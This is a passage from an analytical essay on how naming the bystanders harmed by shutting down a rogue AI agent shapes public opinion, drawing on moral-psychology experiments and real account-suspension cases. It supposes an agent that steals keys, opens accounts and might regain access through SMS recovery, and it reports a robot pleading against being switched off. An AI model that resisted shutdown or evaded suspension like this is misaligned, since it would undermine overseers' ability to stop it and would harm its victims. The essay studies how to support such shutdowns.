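The evidence is firmer for moral judgments. Jamison, Yay and Feldman replicated the bias in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*. The meta-analysis *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022) combined 21 samples and found an average difference of *g* = 0.45, with a 95% interval from 0.14 to 0.77. (Hedges' *g* is nearly the same as Cohen's *d*.) This means that a random person judging a harmful action has about a 62% chance of condemning it more than a random person judging harmful inaction. The equivalent figure for identification in Lee and Feeley's meta-analysis was 53%. The 2022 meta-analysis showed some sign of publication bias. It also found a weaker effect for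 decisions than for judgments of morality and blame, so some onlookers may condemn a suspension that they would have ordered themselves.

### Experiments that harm an identified person

Few experiments vary whether the person harmed by a decision is identified, and most of those concern life and death. The experiment in Ritov and Garcia's *Ventilator allocations* (2022) comes closest to a shutdown because helping one person meant taking something away from another. The 255 participants imagined running a hospital during the COVID-19 pandemic. A 35-year-old man would die without a ventilator, and the only way to provide one was to disconnect an 83-year-old man. When the story named neither man, 55.6% of participants would disconnect the older one, compared with 42.6% when it named both.

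Another 469 people considered either this choice or one in which both men arrived together and neither was on the ventilator yet. They answered on a seven-point scale, with higher numbers meaning more support for giving the ventilator to the younger man.

| | Patients unnamed | Patients named |
|---|---|---|
| Older man already on the ventilator | 4.35 | 3.88 |
| Neither man on the ventilator | 5.39 | 4.94 |

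Naming the patients lowered support for the younger man by nearly half a point in both situations. Having to take the ventilator from the older man lowered it by about a full point, although the questions in the two situations also differed slightly. The loss seems to have an effect separate from that of the names and about twice as large. If the same is true of suspensions, much of the opposition would arise even if no newspaper identified the bakery.

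Across Ritov and Garcia's three studies, naming the patients reduced the share of people who favoured the younger man by about 11 percentage points, a larger effect than the charity replications suggest. But two of the three results barely reached statistical significance, and the stories named both patients, whereas in a shutdown usually only the people who lose out are identified.

Their remaining study, with 350 people, bears on whether it matters that a victim is already determined. Participants who considered a hypothetical future case were about as willing to disconnect the older patient (4.24 out of 7) as those who considered an unnamed patient already in the hospital (4.28). Those who read the patients' names were less willing (3.74). A definite victim therefore did not appear to cause reluctance on its own. This counts against the idea that people will accept a suspension rule more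 easily than the list of accounts it later produces, at least when the list has no names.

Wiss and colleagues offered a similar choice with real measles vaccines. One dose was meant for a single Kenyan child, but participants could deny it to that child and have five others vaccinated instead. When the five were unidentified, as prevented victims usually are, 49% of Americans left the vaccine with the single child if that child was identified, and 36% did so if the child was unidentified. Among Swedish students the figures were 27% and 34%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So about half of the Americans were willing to take a vaccine from an identified child to help five unidentified ones, and many of those who refused would probably have refused even if the child had been unidentified.

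Results from the trolley problem are also mixed. Costa-Lopes, Mata and Mendonça (2021), in *Real people or mere numbers?*, asked participants how acceptable it would be to divert a runaway trolley towards a smaller group of men. Names, ages and photographs made no reliable difference when one man would die to save five. When three would die to save five, these details made people more reluctant to divert the trolley in an experiment with 152 participants but not in a follow-up with 338.

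Evidence on policies is closer to a debate about shutdown rules. *Affirmative action and other group tradeoff policies* (Ritov and Zamir, 2014) reports five experiments comparing hypothetical procedures with the same overall harm and benefit. People were less supportive when they could identify those who stood to lose, including under procedures that had nothing to do with civil rights. By contrast, *Harnessing the Identifiability Effect to Enhance Public Support for Redistributive Taxes* (Lewinsohn-Zamir and Ritov) found that identifying a single recipient increased support for redistributive taxes. A provider that recovered the agent's queue might therefore gain some support by introducing one of the firms on it, if the firm agreed.

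People may also suspect a bystander whose identity is unknown. Danielson, Conway and Vonasch (2024), in *What I don't know can hurt you*, asked 464 Americans whether a pilot should bomb a farmhouse that held a maker of chemical weapons and one other person. Only 24.2% said yes when the other person was an innocent civilian, compared with 58.5% when nobody knew who the person was. The unknown person might have been an enemy, so this differs from just leaving out a name. The provider's list on Friday is similarly ambiguous because the agent opened most of the 400 accounts. By identifying the bakery, the newspaper also clears it of suspicion.

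These experiments are too few and too varied to support a reliable estimate of how much weight people give an identified bystander. They also involve death or serious disease, so naming the victim may matter less when a business loses a day's orders. A better test would describe the same suspension to all participants, vary whether the locked-out business is identified, and separately vary whether the provider causes the loss or merely fails to prevent it.

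### Responsibility for a traceable loss

Being responsible for a harm is separate from being able to identify its victim. On Friday evening the provider is about to harm customers it hasn't identified, while a newspaper reader on Saturday knows about the bakery but didn't harm it.

If the baker asks who shut down the order page, the provider can tell from its logs which employee did it and when. If the provider waits and the agent robs a hundred firms, people can also blame the agent, the company that built it and whoever left a password exposed. Baron and Ritov mention an old argument against seeding hurricanes, a proposal to weaken the storms by treating their clouds. According to the argument, seeding would be wrong even if it reduced the total damage, because the altered storm would hurt different people and the decision makers would be responsible for them. They also point out that drug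 companies were liable for harm from well-made, compulsory vaccines but not for harm from failing to produce vaccines.

People expect to regret harmful actions more than harmful inaction. Baron and Ritov asked 62 students to compare two investors who had each missed a better result, one by switching shares and the other by keeping them. About two-thirds thought the investor who had kept the shares would feel better. When both investors had got the better result, 55–58% thought the one who had switched would feel better, though this majority could have been due to chance. Acting may therefore increase satisfaction as well as regret, but a provider that shuts down an agent is unlikely to get much satisfaction from the robberies it prevents.

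Ritov and Baron (1995), in *Outcome Knowledge, Regret, and Omission Bias*, found that people tolerated less risk from a vaccine when the decision maker would learn the outcome. A provider will hear about the bakery but probably never about the firms it saved. Knowing whom a decision harms may add guilt. In three experiments, *The Effects of Victim Anonymity on Unethical Behavior* (2016) found that people treated anonymous victims worse than identifiable ones, and that anticipated guilt explained the difference. Ritov and Garcia recommend having people who don't know the patients allocate ventilators. A provider could likewise show its incident team what each account does, such as running a clinic's patient files, but not who owns it.

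Once the bakery's account is suspended, omission bias may favour leaving it suspended. Restoring the account is also an action, and if the agent returns through it, any theft can be traced to the employee who restored it. Baron and Ritov describe an earlier study in which people favoured giving up the status quo when keeping it required action. An employee may therefore hesitate to restore even an innocent customer's account. The baker, however, will see restoration as the end of a wrong, and onlookers may agree.

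Waiting doesn't protect the provider from blame for long either. If the agent robs a firm on Sunday, the firm becomes an identified victim, and its lawyers may ask why the provider did nothing after discovering the agent on Friday.

### Is it a mistake to favour identified people?

The philosopher Norman Daniels at first thought the preference for identified people could have no moral force, but later concluded that reasonable people can disagree about it. One argument for the preference is that identified people face a concentrated risk. Suppose the agent could reach a million firms and would rob a hundred of them. Each firm has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being robbed, while the bakery is certain to lose its Saturday orders. If fairness requires the provider to justify its decision to the bakery and each firm separately, the bakery has a much stronger complaint than any single firm.

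Johann Frick defends a version of this view called ex ante contractualism. Contractualists ask whether a decision can be justified to each person individually, without adding up small complaints from many people. "Ex ante" means that the strength of a complaint depends on the person's prospects before the outcome is known. In one of Frick's examples, a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. A second would protect 999,000 completely, but the other 1,000 would die. If doctors know which 1,000 children will die, those children have a strong complaint against the second vaccine. If every child instead has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, the second vaccine may offer each of them better prospects, even though about as many will die.

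This reasoning favours adopting a suspension rule before any incident. If twelve of the provider's 50,000 customers will be locked out, each faces a 0.024% risk, and all of them may gain from stopping rogue agents quickly. On Saturday the bakery's loss is certain, and its complaint looks much stronger. Defenders of the view have to say whether to assess complaints when the rule is adopted or when it is applied. The law has a similar problem. Lewinsohn-Zamir, Ritov and Kogut (2017), in *Law and Identifiability*, observe that legislators usually make rules for unidentified people while judges deal with identified ones, so the two may treat similar cases differently.

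Comparing complaints one at a time also makes it hard to account for how many are harmed. If the agent could reach a hundred million firms and would rob 10,000, each firm's risk would still be 1 in 10,000, so no firm would have a stronger complaint than before. Frick allows that other considerations, such as the total harm, can outweigh such comparisons.

Caspar Hare argues on the other side that we have obligations to merely statistical people, even when there is no fact about who they would have been. One way to see the appeal of this position is to imagine a sealed envelope containing the name of a firm that the agent will rob. If the provider opened it, that firm would be an identified victim facing a certain loss. If the provider would give that loss as much weight as the bakery's, whatever name it read, it seems odd to give it less weight while the envelope is sealed. A defender of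 concentrated risk could reply that often no such envelope could exist, because the agent's targets aren't settled yet. Hare would reply that a robbery is just as bad for its victim whether or not the target was settled in advance.

Neither side has much reason to favour someone because of a name or photograph. The older man on the ventilator faced the same danger whether or not participants knew his name, so concentrated risk can't explain why naming the patients changed their answers. Concentrated risk could explain some of the reluctance to suspend an account when suspension is certain to hurt some people and would spare others only a small risk. A general principle against harming innocent people could explain more of that reluctance, but it applies to unidentified customers too.

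### Which objections would last

An objection based on principle should persist when someone learns more, but a passing emotion may not. Learning about the hundred firms might calm a reader whose anger came from a photograph of the baker. It would do less for someone who thinks it is wrong for a provider to harm one innocent business to protect others, because that person's objection was not that too few firms would benefit.

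Baron and Ritov say that omission bias occurs even when people are aware of it, and that people may endorse the rule behind it. In the experiments by Wiss and colleagues, about a third of participants left the vaccine with the one child, even though they could see that five children stood to gain. Some may have thought it wrong to take away a vaccine meant for somebody else, while others may simply have accepted the default.

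A provider could test whether people oppose a suspension out of sympathy for a particular person or on principle. It would tell some people that the suspension hurts a named bakery and others that it hurts "a small business", then ask their views before and after they read a credible estimate of how many firms it protects, and again a month later. If sympathy drives the opposition, it should be higher at first among those told about the named bakery, and the gap should then shrink. If principle drives it, opposition should be about the same in both groups and change little.

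People who object on principle to a suspension may still accept one that treats bystanders better. The provider could state the rule in its contracts, pay customers for lost business and give them a quick way to prove that an account is theirs. Someone who thinks it wrong to make a bakery bear the cost of stopping an agent may change their mind if the provider pays for the lost orders, but probably not if it raises its estimate of how many firms the suspension would protect from a hundred to two hundred.

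## Blame, innocence and sympathy for the AI agent itself

The baker did nothing to let the agent in, and nearly all the victims in the charity experiments were just as blameless. Other account holders may have been careless or helped the agent on purpose, and a newspaper profile of one of them could make readers less sympathetic. People might also feel anger or pity toward the agent itself once they know it by name.

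### When identification lowers sympathy

*Someone to blame* (Kogut, 2011) reports five studies on helping people who might be responsible for their own plight. Some studies used real contributions and others hypothetical ones. In one, the person in need had AIDS, contracted either at birth or through sexual contact. Across the studies, identifying the person could increase help when the person seemed blameless and reduce it when people saw a reason for blame. Kogut argues that a specific person is easier to pity but also easier to blame.

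The reduction was strongest among people who believe in a just world, where others generally get what they deserve. This part of the finding looks shaky. Twardawski, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Role of just-world beliefs, victim identifiability, and the salience of an alternative*, measured blame instead of help. In a pilot with 363 people, identifying the victim strengthened the link between just-world beliefs and blame when no offender was prominent, and weakened it when one was. In their second experiment, which had 1,143 participants and a somewhat different design, people who believed in a just world still blamed victims more, but identifying the victim did not affect this link, whether or not an offender was prominent.

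Being responsible for one's plight reduces help whether or not the victim is identified, which is less surprising. Most people in Erlandsson's forced choices, for example, preferred patients with healthy habits when the numbers were equal. *I'm Moral, but I Won't Help You* (Lee et al., 2014) found in four studies that people who cared more about being moral gave more to blameless recipients, because they felt more empathy, but less to recipients responsible for their plight, because they thought about justice. The readers who are angriest on behalf of the innocent baker may therefore be the least sympathetic to a careless baker.

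Even a blameless business might lose some sympathy if people, rather than nature, caused its trouble. The Association for Psychological Science's *Donations to Disaster Victims* describes research by Zagefka and colleagues in which participants gave more after natural disasters, such as droughts, than after disasters with human causes. The researchers proposed that people blame victims more when a disaster has human causes. A bakery may look as if it did something wrong if its own provider suspended it, but not if a storm knocked it offline.

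### Punishing an identified wrongdoer

If identification strengthens blame, it should also make people harsher towards wrongdoers. *The Devil You Know* (Small and Loewenstein, 2005) tested this with a game. Players could share money with their group, which benefited everyone, or keep it for themselves. Those who shared could then spend their own money to punish those who had not. They punished identified wrongdoers more than unidentified ones, even though the identification revealed nothing meaningful about the person. The punishers' reported anger accounted for the difference. Small and Loewenstein concluded that people feel any emotion, kind or hostile, more strongly towards an identified person.

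Several later studies found the opposite. *The Influence of Offender Identifiability in Second- and Third-Party Punishment*, by Blanke and Twardawski, cites a 2009 experiment in which Baron and Ritov also expected identification to increase punishment, but participants wanted to punish identified offenders less. Lewinsohn-Zamir, Ritov and Kogut found more leniency towards identified people who had littered or broken a contract. *What's in a Name?* (2019), by Barak-Corren and Lewinsohn-Zamir, reports leniency for a more serious offence, sexual harassment. When people knew who the accused was, fewer of them saw the case as harassment, and support for measures against the accused fell.

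Blanke and Twardawski suspect the results differ because the punishers had different roles. Small and Loewenstein's punishers had lost money to the wrongdoers, while the participants in the other studies were mostly onlookers. Another experiment by Kogut fits this idea. Participants punished an identified offender more when they took the victim's perspective and less when they took the offender's. In a follow-up where participants took neither perspective, they were again more lenient towards the identified offender.

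The explanation is plausible, but it comes from a few studies that also differed in other ways. Blanke and Twardawski designed a direct test in which people read about a pickpocket who robs either them or someone else. Conry-Murray (2024) reports in *Punishing Offenders* that the plan was accepted before any data existed, which protects the test from the selective reporting that inflated the early research on victims.

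If Blanke and Twardawski are right, learning who helped the agent would make the firms it robbed want harsher treatment for that person, but might make the newspaper's readers more lenient.

### Three kinds of account holder

Of the three kinds of customer, only one whose account the agent stole, such as the baker, counts as a bystander. If identifying this customer has any effect, it should increase sympathy, though probably not by much. The newspaper also has to report the theft, because a reader who learns only that the provider suspended an account "linked to a rogue agent" may assume that the baker was running the agent.

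A marketing consultant might give an agent a company credit card, remove the spending limit and go on holiday. The agent then starts opening accounts of its own, and the provider suspends the consultant's account along with the agent's. Kogut's studies suggest that a profile of the consultant would do little to increase sympathy and might reduce it.

How much it does so may depend on the consultant's reputation. Boyer, Chantland and Safra (2024), in *When to Blame Victims for Negligence*, explain blame as a way for people to avoid the burden of helping a victim while not looking mean. If so, people should be readier to blame a victim already known to be uncooperative, a prediction the researchers tested in four preregistered studies. WashU's *Why do we blame the victim?* describes the materials, invented news stories that participants believed, such as one about a driver who crashed while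 texting. A consultant who had ignored the provider's earlier warnings would probably get less sympathy than a good customer who made the same mistake.

The third kind of account holder knowingly shelters the agent. This could be a small hosting firm that takes the agent's payments and ignores complaints, or someone who thinks the agent is conscious and wants to save it. Most people would think the suspension was deserved, and identifying the account holder could make the agent's victims angrier. Onlookers' reactions are harder to predict, but they may be more lenient towards an identified person than towards "a hosting firm", particularly if the newspaper explains why that person sheltered the agent.

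A careless or complicit account holder may still have innocent customers. If the hosting firm also runs a clinic's website, the clinic is a bystander, and opponents of the shutdown would do better to talk about the clinic than about the firm's owner. The clinic has reason to be careful about how it seeks publicity. In Barak-Corren and Lewinsohn-Zamir's experiments, identified women who were willing to make their names public fared worse than those who preferred privacy, although the pattern reversed for men. The same may not hold for businesses.

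### When nobody knows who was at fault

These three kinds are easy to tell apart on paper. On Saturday, however, the provider may know only that the agent used the bakery's keys, and not whether it stole them or the baker posted them online by mistake. Suppose onlookers think there is a probability *q* that the account holder was at fault. Let *g* be the concern that identification adds for an innocent person and *l* the concern that it removes for someone at fault. If people average the two possibilities, the expected effect of identification is

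(1 − *q*)*g* − *ql*,

which is positive only when *q* < *g*/(*g* + *l*). If the gain and the loss are the same size, identification helps the baker as long as onlookers think fault is less likely than not. If the loss is three times the gain, the threshold falls to 25%. No study has measured *l* for a suspended account, so these figures only illustrate how suspicion could cancel a small gain.

People may not keep *q* separate from the harm, either. *Experimental evidence of subtle victim blame in the absence of explicit blame* reports an experiment with 254 people about a patient whose sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, had an uncertain cause. Participants rated how likely the patient's own avoidable behaviour was to have caused the illness. The average rating was 3.44 when the patient suffered severely and 2.95 when the suffering was mild. Severity did not reliably change the ratings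 of causes that the patient could hardly control.

The difference is about *d* = 0.38, so a random person who read about severe suffering had about a 61% chance of suspecting the patient more than a random person who read about mild suffering did. If the same happens after a suspension, people would be more likely to suspect a clinic that has lost its patient files than a bakery that has lost a day's orders. People would still be more concerned about the larger loss, but some of the extra concern could turn into blame for the clinic for not protecting its password.

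Uncertainty can also make people more willing to harm someone, as in Danielson and colleagues' farmhouse experiment. A provider could exploit this by not saying which customers were at fault, but that would be unfair to the baker, and providers sometimes suspend the wrong people. If the provider stated that the agent stole the keys, it would lose some support, but the baker would have a better chance of compensation.

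### The agent as wrongdoer

Identifying an AI agent by name would not necessarily help it, because many people would see it as the culprit. Small and Loewenstein's result implies that support for stopping it should rise once people can direct their anger at a particular agent instead of at "unauthorised automated activity". Identifying a bystander would instead make a shutdown less popular.

The earlier condition for opposition to exceed support, *bw* > *v*, can include the wish to punish the agent. Let *p* be the strength of that wish, where concern for one prevented victim counts as 1. The condition becomes *bw* > *v* + *p*, or *w* > (*v* + *p*)/*b*. For twelve customers and a hundred firms, the threshold for *w* is 8.3 without any wish to punish. It rises to 10 if *p* is 20, and to 11.7 if naming the agent doubles *p* to 40.

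This prediction could still hold despite onlookers' leniency towards identified human offenders, which Blanke and Twardawski attribute largely to empathy and an interest in the offender's reasons. If readers feel no empathy for software, they have less reason to be lenient, and their anger could dominate even though the agent did nothing to them.

A name alone may not be enough to produce anger. In the third experiment of *Of facts and faces* (2025), people who had witnessed unfair treatment could spend chips to intervene. Learning a name and a personal fact about the offender or the victim did not change their decisions. In an earlier experiment with photographs of both people, participants spent more when the victim looked straight at them. An AI agent has no face, though a newspaper may well illustrate a story about one with a picture of a menacing robot.

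Describing the agent in human terms also seems to have little effect on people's views. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 718 Americans articles about language models or recommendation systems. Some versions described systems that "think" and "make decisions", while others presented the same content in mechanical terms. Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by their responsibility for various harms. They also answered other questions, including whether people might become unable to turn off advanced AI. The human terms had at most a small effect on their answers.

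Another 97 people read articles warning of severe dangers from AI, and their views changed substantially. A government seeking support for a shutdown would therefore probably gain more from explaining what the agent had done than from giving it a sinister name. However, Hou and colleagues did not test a name for a particular agent, and their participants read general articles, not news of a theft.

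Readers who hold the developer responsible may also be angry at the developer rather than the agent. They may want a fine or a lawsuit and have no particular wish to see the agent punished. They may still want somebody to stop the agent, just as people want a runaway lorry stopped without blaming it.

### Switching off a robot that objects

Some people may feel sorry for the agent instead. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) tested this with 85 people in Germany, nearly all students. Each participant spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week's activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. An experimenter secretly controlled the robot from another room.

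Afterwards, a voice on a loudspeaker told participants that they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of them, the robot then called out, "Please do not switch me off!" and added that it was scared. Of the 43 people who heard this, 13 left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who didn't hear it. The difference is about 28 percentage points, with a 95% interval from roughly 13 to 42, so the objection clearly made people more likely to leave the robot on, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

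Those who switched the robot off took an average of 10.0 seconds to try when it objected and 4.7 seconds when it stayed silent. Horstmann and colleagues also had the robot joke and talk about itself in one version and keep strictly to the task in the other.

| The robot's manner | Average hesitation after an objection | Average hesitation without an objection |
|---|---|---|
| Personal and joking | 6.2 seconds | 5.1 seconds |
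| Strictly task-focused | 14.4 seconds | 4.3 seconds |

People hesitated longest over the task-focused robot, not the friendly one, which suggests that sympathy wasn't the whole explanation. A sudden plea from a machine that had shown no feelings may have confused them. Some participants left the robot on because they felt sorry for it or didn't want to act against its will, but others were curious about what it would do next or worried about doing something wrong.

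Participants also lost nothing by leaving Nao on. Nobody had told them the robot was dangerous, and they were told over the loudspeaker that they could choose whether to switch it off. Horstmann and colleagues describe other experiments in which people were given orders and obeyed. In a version of Stanley Milgram's obedience study with a robot as the student, every participant gave it the maximum electric shock, although many were uncomfortable. In another experiment, every participant followed an instruction to smash a small robot with a hammer. An employee ordered to suspend 400 accounts is closer to the people in these experiments than to the participants in the Nao study.

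Nao's objection did not reliably delay participants with strongly negative views of robots, and an agent that has been stealing payment details is likely to provoke such views. The greater risk may come from an agent that can talk to the person shutting it down for longer than Nao did, and can argue as well as plead. A provider can avoid this risk by letting staff suspend accounts without exchanging messages with the agent.

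None of these experiments compared an identified robot with an unidentified one. Nao was a particular robot in the room in every condition, so the refusals show the effect of its plea, not of identification. Hou and colleagues did not ask participants whether they felt sorry for an AI system, but their results suggest that describing one in human terms would not have the same effect as a direct appeal.

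### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

Real protests against the withdrawal of an AI model also reflect users' own interests. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. The company was replacing the model, which had not gone rogue. Many users complained immediately. Some said they had lost a friend or a source of comfort, while others preferred GPT-4o's writing or had built their work around it.

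Within about a day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that paying subscribers could have GPT-4o back. He wrote that people seemed more attached to particular models than to earlier technology, and that suddenly withdrawing models they relied on for work had been a mistake. OpenAI promised plenty of notice before any later withdrawal. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT again, and it did so on 13 February despite renewed protests. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but with hundreds of millions of users, that could still be several hundred thousand people.

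The protests in August therefore won an exemption for subscribers and a revision of the procedure, and delayed the withdrawal by about six months, but did not make the company abandon it. That delay would be harmless for most old products but could be very damaging if the model were running a rogue agent.

Users who protested the removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT mostly described their own loss rather than sympathy for the model. Someone who grieves for a companion has lost something, and so has a novelist who can no longer get the same help with a draft. Sympathy for the model would mean caring what happened to it even if the user lost nothing. In August 2025 developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, so the model was still running. Protesters who knew this and still demanded its return to ChatGPT were asking for access, though others may have believed that OpenAI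 was destroying it.

Researchers could separate the motives by offering users a choice between a replacement they could not tell apart from GPT-4o and a promise to keep the original running where they could never reach it. Users who mainly missed the service would take the replacement, while those who cared about the model for its own sake might choose the promise. Users attached to that particular companion might accept neither.

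If a rogue agent ran on a popular model, shutting down the whole model would affect such users as bystanders, and a reporter could easily find one willing to talk. Some would need a substitute model and time to move their work. For those worried about the model itself, the developer could keep a copy of its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) in secure storage where the agent could not run.

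## What happened when real accounts and servers were cut off

For years, companies and courts have cut off accounts and servers to stop fraud, spam and malware, and some bystanders have lost service as a result. A few got an exemption within minutes, while others waited months. None of the cases described here began with a rogue agent, but they involved real losses, unlike most of the experiments.

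### One developer and 11.4 million accounts

On 28 November 2026, programmer Noah Dunnagan posted a screenshot of his disabled Google account on X. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reports that millions of people saw the post. Google's notice said that a computer program or bot might have created the account, according to Ammon News' *Google admits it's been banning accounts by mistake*. Dunnagan had been trying to use Antigravity, Google's AI coding app, and many developers concluded that they could lose their email and photos because of a Google AI subscription.

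Google restored Dunnagan's account within a day. In a statement on 30 November, it called the suspension a mistake by its anti-hijacking systems and said it had nothing to do with AI use. It also promised to let many more people unlock suspended accounts themselves by text message. InternetUA's *Google розширює відновлення акаунтів через SMS* (2026) gives the starting date as 1 December and notes that the option won't work in every case. Google thus made an exception for Dunnagan and changed account recovery for other users, but it did not abandon automated suspensions.

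Sympathy for Dunnagan probably explains little of this. His account was a secondary one, according to TechSpot's *Google expands SMS verification after developer gets wrongfully banned* (2026), so he had lost much less than the baker. The developers Sharma quotes mostly worried about themselves. One said he was terrified of using his own subscription, and others suggested opening a spare account before trying Google's models. A second developer, Ed Andersen, then said Google had frozen his payments account over a payment for fried chicken, which also stopped his advertising income. Elon Musk also warned about people being unable to buy food.

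Google's customers could easily imagine the same thing happening to them as happened to Dunnagan, whereas donors who read about Rokia were in no danger of ending up in her situation. An identified victim can therefore cause resistance by alerting other people to a risk they share, even if nobody feels sorry for the victim. A newspaper story about the bakery might have the same effect on every small business that uses the provider. If shared risk is the cause, the complaints should come mainly from the provider's own customers, but if sympathy is the cause, people who use other providers should complain about as much.

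The revision may also let a rogue agent recover its accounts, a risk that nobody in the dispute had reason to mention. A text message shows only that somebody controls a phone number, so an agent that had rented a number might pass the same check.

Most suspensions attract no attention. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, bans accounts for breaking its usage policy, terms of service or rules on supported regions. From January to June 2026, it banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, according to its transparency page (Anthropic, 2026). These figures cover ordinary enforcement, not rogue agents. The table adds figures for late 2024, early 2025 and late 2025.

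| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6 |

Bans and appeals both rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, while reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes or become more willing to correct them. The totals aren't enough to determine which, or how many bans were wrong. If 10.6% of all 11.4 million bans had been mistakes, about 1.2 million people would have lost their accounts unfairly. That estimate is probably far too high, because people who know they broke the rules, or who run thousands of fake accounts, have less reason to appeal.

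Still, the company granted 42,000 exemptions in six months, or more than 230 a day, and very few of these account holders could have been known to the public. An ordinary appeal identifies its author to the reviewer, but about nine in ten appeals failed.

Public attention doesn't guarantee an exemption. *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (published by the Chinese outlet 新智元, October 2026) described a wave of complaints about Claude bans, with online discussion reaching the million mark. One developer had published a detailed account of losing a paid subscription on 3 October. Anthropic refused the developer's first appeal without citing a specific rule and replied to the second that its decision was final. Google, by contrast, soon admitted that it had made a mistake. The article is a collection of complaints, and some of the people in it may have broken the rules.

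### How bystanders got their access back

The case most like the suspension of the 400 accounts also involved Google. On 19 May 2026 its cloud division suspended the production account of Railway, which hosts customers' software. In Railway's *Incident Report*, Khanduri and De Arkland (2026) write that the account was suspended by mistake, as part of an automated action that affected many accounts. According to TechRadar's *'We are livid and still trying to get all the details'* (2026), Google had detected a surge of abuse, particularly cryptocurrency mining, and had warned the affected users. Railway says that nobody contacted customers beforehand.

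Railway's monitoring alerted its staff at 22:10 UTC. They found the cause nine minutes later, filed an urgent ticket and contacted their account manager at Google, who had the account restored by 22:29. Public sympathy can't have played any part, because the public had barely had time to notice. Railway was a customer worth at least $10 million a year, according to TechRadar, citing The Register, whereas the bakery probably has no account manager to call on a Saturday.

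Access returned far sooner than service did. Railway's disks became usable only at 23:54 and its network at about 01:30, and the outage lasted roughly eight hours. Google had not touched the software Railway ran on its own machines and on Amazon's cloud, but those systems relied on Google's cloud for directions to the right machine, so they became unreachable as soon as their stored directions expired. An exemption therefore helps less than it seems to if the shutdown has already broken something that takes hours to repair. A provider that expects to restore innocent accounts quickly could look for a way to pause them while leaving their disks and networks intact.

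More than three million people use Railway, and Google's suspension list would have shown them as a single customer. A clinic that relied on Railway would have lost its patient files without appearing in any of Google's records. The provider that counts twelve customers among its 400 accounts could also be undercounting the people affected, because one of the twelve might serve thousands of others.

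Google had not publicly explained the suspension when InfoQ published *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026). Railway decided to keep Google's cloud only as a backup, and another victim, one of Railway's own customers, made an emergency move to Microsoft's cloud. Customers can put pressure on a provider by leaving, without having to persuade anybody. Their precautions could also make a later shutdown of a rogue agent harder, because once Railway can keep running when any one cloud supplier suspends it, so can an agent hidden among its customers.

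Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave several people their accounts back only after a newspaper took an interest. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises an investigation by The New York Times. Camille Hanson and her husband, who live in Portugal, taught English through accounts with nearly a million followers. In March 2026 Meta flagged the accounts for deletion, accusing Hanson of fraud and deception, and a week later it rejected her appeal and ruled out another. Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, lost her accounts because of alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken control of them. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the Times intervened.

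Rodney's position resembles the baker's, since an intruder misused an innocent person's account and the platform punished its owner. The accusation probably made it harder for her to find support, as Kogut's studies of blame would suggest. Few people want to speak up for someone a large company has linked to child abuse.

More than 60,000 people signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals. Constantin reports that Meta restored some accounts, but reports no such change in procedure. A newspaper's questions helped Rodney more than the petition helped other users. Cost is a simpler explanation for this difference than the singularity effect. Restoring one account takes a few minutes, while human review of every appeal requires a large staff, and Meta had recently laid off people who did that work.

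A Meta spokesman said the company's new AI tools made 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and caught 10% more violations, and that older tools had banned all five accounts the Times asked about. By Meta's own figures, if human staff would have wrongly banned 100,000 people, the AI tools would wrongly ban 87,000, and going back to human decisions would hurt 13,000 more people, whom nobody could identify in advance. But the figures don't address the petition's request for humans to hear appeals, because Meta could let software make the first decision and still pay people to correct its mistakes.

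### Bystanders in two botnet cases

Courts have had to deal with large numbers of bystanders in cases involving botnets, which are networks of infected computers that criminals control remotely. In June 2014 Microsoft obtained a court order to take control of more than 20 internet domains from No-IP, a company that gives home computers and cameras a stable web address. Microsoft wanted to block some 18,000 addresses linked to two families of malware and let all other traffic through, but its servers couldn't handle the traffic. No-IP said about four million addresses and 1.8 million customers were affected, and complained that Microsoft had never asked it to block the malicious addresses.

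Microsoft returned the domains within days. In a settlement on 9 July, it accepted that No-IP's owner had not knowingly helped the criminals, and the two companies agreed to disable the malicious addresses permanently, which replaced the seizure with a narrower measure against the same targets. No individual customer became famous, but the customers who were cut off had a company to speak for them, with lawyers and a technical alternative to offer. Microsoft also had a good reason to stop regardless of public opinion, because its servers had failed.

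In the DNSChanger case, officials considered the effect on bystanders before cutting anyone off. The malware had changed settings on about four million computers so that criminals' servers directed their web traffic. The FBI broke up the group in November 2011, but switching off those servers would have cut most of the infected computers off from the web. A court therefore allowed a non-profit organisation to run clean replacement servers until 8 March 2012, and later extended the deadline to 9 July. More than 200,000 computers still depended on the replacement servers when they were switched off, although some internet providers kept their own customers connected.

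Concern for those computer owners delayed the cut-off by eight months, even though nobody outside the case could have named one of them. Decision-makers will evidently change a plan to protect statistical bystanders when they have counted them. This agrees with Erlandsson's finding that people take numbers seriously when they can see both groups. The delay also did little harm, because the clean servers had already stopped the criminals from redirecting traffic. Delaying the suspension of 400 accounts would leave the agent free to steal, but the provider could still have clean replacement accounts ready for any customers it locks out.

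### The cases side by side

| Case | Who became publicly known | Number affected | When access returned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
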